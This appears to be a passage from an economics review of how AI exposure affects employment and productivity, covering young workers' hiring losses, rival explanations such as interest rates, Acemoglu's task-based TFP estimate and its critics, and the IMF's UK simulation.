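The IMF's classification treats high-complementarity occupations as relatively safe, but workers need a way into them. In their 2024 note, Cazzaniga and colleagues found that graduates in Brazil and the United Kingdom often moved from exposed jobs with low complementarity to jobs with high complementarity, while people without higher education found this harder. Jaumotte and colleagues call the low-complementarity jobs stepping stones for the young, who are more likely than older workers to hold them.

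Suppose graduates at a firm usually spend three years preparing routine reports before they become managers, and AI takes over the reports. The managers' jobs may be well protected, but the firm now hires fewer graduates whom it could later promote. An index that scores each occupation separately would rate the managers as safe and miss the effect on graduates who hoped to become managers.

The payroll data fit this account, since the losses are among young workers and come from reduced hiring. But nobody has yet shown that these workers later fail to reach high-complementarity jobs. The job moves in Brazil and Britain happened before generative AI was common, and firms may train beginners in other ways, such as hiring them directly into more advanced work with help from AI.

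### What else could explain the losses

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Frank and colleagues estimated that unemployment risk in a fully exposed occupation group is 66 percent lower than in an unexposed one when rates are at zero, but only 19 percent lower when rates are at 5 percent. ChatGPT seems to have had a large effect if they leave out this effect of interest rates, but once they account for it, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explains almost none of the remaining variation.

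Separating the effect of AI from that of interest rates is difficult because the federal funds rate was above 3 percent in only two months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and their estimate for young workers stayed at 18 points. The sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may fit office work poorly. But the gap they measured kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall. Interest rates probably explain part of the deterioration in 2022 and 2023 but are a less convincing explanation for what happened later.

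Employers had also hired heavily in exposed occupations during the pandemic and later cut back. In the payroll data, the most exposed young workers gained 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. About 13 of those points reverse the earlier gain, leaving 17 that a return to normal can't explain. The gap for young workers also persists when the economists exclude technology firms or computer occupations. But they describe these checks for exposure in general, so it is less clear that the difference between automating and augmenting use would also persist.

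Factors other than AI may also have reduced employment. From 2022, US tax law required firms to spread deductions for software development over several years, which made programmers more expensive to employ until Congress restored immediate deductions for domestic work in 2025. Remote work may have made it harder for firms to train beginners. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whom Frank and colleagues cite, found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell at similar rates, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI affects entry-level jobs first.

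Layoff and unemployment figures can also miss losses. A firm that stops recruiting junior programmers dismisses nobody, and a graduate it would have hired can't claim benefits as an unemployed programmer. This seems to be happening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in exposed occupations were leaving or losing their jobs less often than before, and that the employment gap came from hiring. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) found that growth in the number of workers under 30 was about 19 percent lower in the most exposed quarter of occupations than in the least exposed, with no matching rise in their unemployment. Young people switching to other occupations could produce the same pattern, though Dominski and Lee think this less likely.

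The reassuring unemployment figures from Frank and colleagues and from Massenkoff and McCrory are therefore weak evidence about people trying to enter these occupations. Frank and colleagues also examined millions of LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. But the shortfall began before ChatGPT, and recent graduates were also less likely to get well-paid jobs in general. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum found that junior employment fell from 2023 at firms that advertised generative AI roles, relative to firms that did not. But Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment in the same data had already begun to lag senior employment in mid-2022, also before ChatGPT.

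## From exposed tasks to productivity: Acemoglu's estimate and the IMF's simulation

Economists also use exposure scores to forecast how much AI will raise productivity. The size of the gain matters for jobs because cheaper production increases demand for the work people still do, and a small gain can't make up for many lost tasks. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labor and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. A year earlier, Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual US productivity growth for a decade.

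### How task savings add up

Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, a result by the economist Charles Hulten. According to the theorem, a small productivity gain in one part of an economy raises TFP in the whole economy by the size of the gain times that part's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 10 percent, TFP rises by 0.2 percent. For all the tasks that AI affects, this gives

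TFP gain = GDP share of affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

The theorem is exact only for very small changes in an economy with competitive markets. If a task becomes much cheaper and firms don't want much more of it, its share of GDP shrinks, and further savings on it raise productivity by less. The gains Acemoglu estimates are so small that this effect hardly changes the result.

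| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US labor tasks exposed to AI, weighted by wages | from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues | 20% |
| Tasks that firms can profitably hand to AI within ten years | 20% × 23% | 4.6% |
| Saving in the total cost of those tasks | 27% of labor cost × labor's share of about 53% | 14.4% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 4.6% × 14.4% | 0.66% |

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because researchers have mostly measured AI's benefits in tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In a hard task, the right decision depends on a lot of context and there is no objective measure of success, so AI has to learn from what people do. He classifies at most 73 percent of the exposed tasks as easy and assumes AI saves a quarter as much in the rest. The average saving is then about 80 percent of the original (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25), and the TFP gain falls to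 0.53 percent. He calls these assumptions speculative.

GDP should grow somewhat more than TFP because firms will also invest more. If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, GDP rises by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the ten years. If investment responds as it did to earlier automation, the upper estimates are 1.4 to 1.56 percent. With the correction for hard tasks, Acemoglu puts the limit at 0.90 percent. He adds that the extra investment doesn't benefit households the way higher TFP does, because it comes out of their consumption.

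### Why the kind of AI use matters for wages

The formula doesn't require separating automation from augmentation. A 14.4 percent fall in a task's cost produces the same TFP gain whether AI performs the task or helps a person perform it. Acemoglu calls the second case task complementarity, meaning that AI makes workers more productive in tasks they still do. This differs from the IMF's complementarity score, θ. The exposure ratings he uses combine the two cases, which is fine for estimating productivity.

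The difference matters a great deal for wages. Suppose labor receives 60 percent of GDP, AI automates all of the 4.6 percent of labor tasks in Acemoglu's estimate, and workers lose the pay for those tasks. Labor's share then falls to about 57.2 percent. GDP would have to grow by 4.8 percent to keep total wages from falling, which is three times Acemoglu's highest estimate. This is an extreme case, because AI will assist with many of these tasks rather than automate them.

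But assistance doesn't guarantee higher pay either. Suppose paralegals research cases, lawyers argue them, and each group earns 50. AI then makes the paralegals 20 percent more productive. Research is a poor substitute for argument, so the lawyers can't make full use of the extra research and its price falls. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, a 1 percent change in the relative price of the two kinds of work changes the ratio in which firms use them by only 0.5 percent. Total income then rises from 100 to 109. The lawyers' income rises to 59.5, while the paralegals' falls slightly, to 49.6. If the elasticity were 1, each group would earn about 54.8.

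Acemoglu uses this kind of reasoning to argue that AI could increase inequality even if it helps the least skilled workers most, as it did in early experiments. This can happen if the tasks these workers get better at then fall in price. He doesn't expect large wage losses for the affected groups, because exposure to AI is spread more evenly across the population than exposure to earlier automation was. But he predicts lower real earnings for women with little education and a wider gap between income from capital and income from labor.

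### How firm the inputs are

The 20 percent exposure figure depends on how Acemoglu read a scale from Eloundou and colleagues. They had GPT-4 sort tasks into five classes, according to whether AI could do none of the work, less than 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all of it, and scored the classes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu treated each score as the share of the task that AI could do and counted a task as exposed only if that share was more than half, so he left out every task in the 50 to 90 percent class.

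Arnon points this out in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a 2025 study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, and goes back to the definitions of the classes. Under those definitions, as Arnon reads them, 40 percent of labor income is exposed. This reading is closer to what Eloundou and colleagues asked the model to judge, and by itself it would double Acemoglu's estimate to about 1.3 percent.

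The 23 percent figure comes from Svanberg and co-authors, who studied only computer vision. They estimated that AI could profitably perform 23 percent of the exposed vision tasks and would cost more than it saved in the others. The same share probably doesn't apply to language models. A firm that wants to inspect its products by camera often needs a custom system, while one subscription to a language model can help with hundreds of office tasks. If firms could profitably use AI for every exposed task, Acemoglu's other inputs would give a TFP gain of about 2.9 percent over ten years. Even that is less than 0.3 percent a year, so profitability can't explain the whole gap between Acemoglu's estimate and those of the optimists.

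Acemoglu got the 27 percent labor saving by averaging two studies from 2023. Customer service agents with an AI assistant completed 14 percent more tasks, and professionals who used an early version of ChatGPT for short writing tasks worked 40 percent faster. His TFP estimate rises to around 0.9 percent if he adds a third study, in which programmers worked 56 percent faster, or if he allows for cheaper computer chips.

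More studies of this kind wouldn't necessarily change the result. Arnon lists seven, with an average saving of about 25 percent. But most of them measured how much AI helps a person who still does the work, and an AI agent that completes a task alone could save much more. If agents cut labor costs by 90 percent in the same 4.6 percent of tasks, the TFP gain would be about 2.2 percent instead of 0.66. The studies could also overstate the savings, because researchers tend to choose tasks that suit AI, and short experiments leave out firms' costs for checking and reorganization.

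### New products and new science

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the method as well as the inputs. His 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, compares AI to international trade, where many of the benefits come from new goods and from the disappearance of the least productive firms. Acemoglu's formula includes neither, because it counts only savings on things people already do.

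Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could matter more than cost savings on existing ones. He left useful new tasks out of his estimate because they are hard to measure and because he thinks the industry is concentrating on automation and online advertising. He did estimate the harm from bad new tasks, such as manipulative advertising and more addictive social media. In his illustration, AI appears to raise GDP by 2 percent while reducing people's welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of consumption. The calculation rests on a single study of Instagram and TikTok users, so it is a weak guide to other new AI products.

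He also left out AI's effect on science, writing in 2024 that large scientific advances from AI did not seem likely within ten years. His judgment about science already looks wrong. Moll and Imas (2026) write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that AI's capabilities are already exploding, and point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

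It may still turn out to be right about productivity by 2034. A mathematical proof doesn't make anything cheaper until someone finds a use for it, and even discoveries with obvious uses take time to put into practice. Insilico Medicine reported in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026) that it had begun the final stage of trials for a lung drug found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. That would fall within Acemoglu's ten years, but one drug would hardly affect the whole economy's productivity.

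National figures so far show little productivity gain from AI. Harvard economist Jason Furman wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that the signs of such gains are "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, but this is spending on AI, not a gain from using it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, attribute the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly to factors that were at work before generative AI spread. They also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so small gains today are weak evidence of what will happen once firms use it heavily.

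### Other inputs, other answers

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a TFP gain ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares both sets of inputs with those in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute paper that covers three scenarios up to 2030.

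| Estimate | Exposed share | Share where firms use AI | Saving | Labor's share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, rising later | 25%, rising to 40% | varies | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (log) | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
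| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (log) | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (log) | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

(Log savings of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 mean that costs fall by 26, 36 and 55 percent.)

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's because their exposed share is 3 times his, their profitable share 2.2 times and their saving 1.5 times, and these factors multiply. Modest increases in each of Acemoglu's inputs can therefore make the result several times larger. Arnon's estimate is close to Acemoglu's despite the doubled exposure, partly because adoption takes time. In his projection, AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points a year in the early 2030s, and the total gain reaches only 3.7 percent by 2075.

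The IMF managing director's estimate is closer to Aghion and Bunel's. In October 2026, Georgieva wrote that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. This compounds to about 5 percent of output, more than three times Acemoglu's highest figure for US GDP. Moll and Imas go further and consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in that period because new capabilities take a long time to affect GDP.

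Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent, the figure from the first version of his paper, and firms to profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks. He said that very large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", meaning AI that can match people across nearly all kinds of work.

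Acemoglu doesn't expect agents to replace whole workers either. An X-ray technician has about 30 tasks, from taking patient histories to organizing images, and moves easily between them. Acemoglu told *MIT Technology Review* that he doubts agents can do the same (O'Donnell, 2026, *Nobel prize-winning economist remains skeptical of AI claims*). Gupta and Kumar disagree and expect agents to take over the coordination between tasks as well. If they are right, both the profitable share and the savings in Acemoglu's formula are much too low.

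Larger productivity gains do not necessarily benefit workers. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. But workers' share of all income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and almost a fifth of those in cognitive occupations are out of work. In their modest scenario, unemployment rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

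### The IMF's simulation of the United Kingdom

Acemoglu added up savings from individual tasks. Cazzaniga and colleagues at the IMF instead assumed that AI would lower labor's share of British income by 5.5 percentage points, the change observed between 1980 and 2014, and simulated what would follow. The size of the displacement is therefore an assumption. The simulation also can't predict unemployment, because everyone in the model supplies a fixed amount of labor, so workers who lose tasks to AI earn less but keep working.

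The 5.5-point fall is the same in all three scenarios. The scenarios differ in how strongly AI increases demand for occupations with high complementarity, and in whether it also makes workers more productive, mainly in those occupations.

| Scenario | Output | TFP | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complementarity | almost +10% | small rise | Top earners lose labor income but gain more from capital |
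| High complementarity | about the same | about the same | Low earners lose 2%; top earners gain almost 8% |
| High complementarity and high productivity | +16% | almost +4% | Everyone, from 2% for low earners to almost 14% for high earners |

High complementarity alone barely changes total output. It moves demand and income from some occupations to others, and inequality in labor income rises because well-paid workers tend to have higher complementarity. Most of the 10 percent increase in output in the first two scenarios comes from additional capital, and Acemoglu's argument about investment implies that households would benefit by less than the increase in output.

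Everyone gains only in the third scenario, probably because output grows enough there to raise total labor income. If labor's share falls from 60 percent to 54.5 percent, output has to rise by about 10 percent to keep total labor income constant. Output rises by roughly that much in the first two scenarios, so some workers can gain labor income only if others lose it. In the third, output rises by 16 percent and total labor income by about 5 percent, so everyone can gain.

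But the extra output comes from an assumption. Cazzaniga and colleagues set the productivity boost so that output per worker would grow about 1.5 percentage points faster each year for the first ten years. Over a decade, this compounds to 16 percent, the same as the simulated rise in output, so the headline result is largely the assumption restated. They chose 1.5 points because it is at the lower end of estimates from studies of individual firms. That figure is about ten times the annual GDP gain in Acemoglu's highest estimate.
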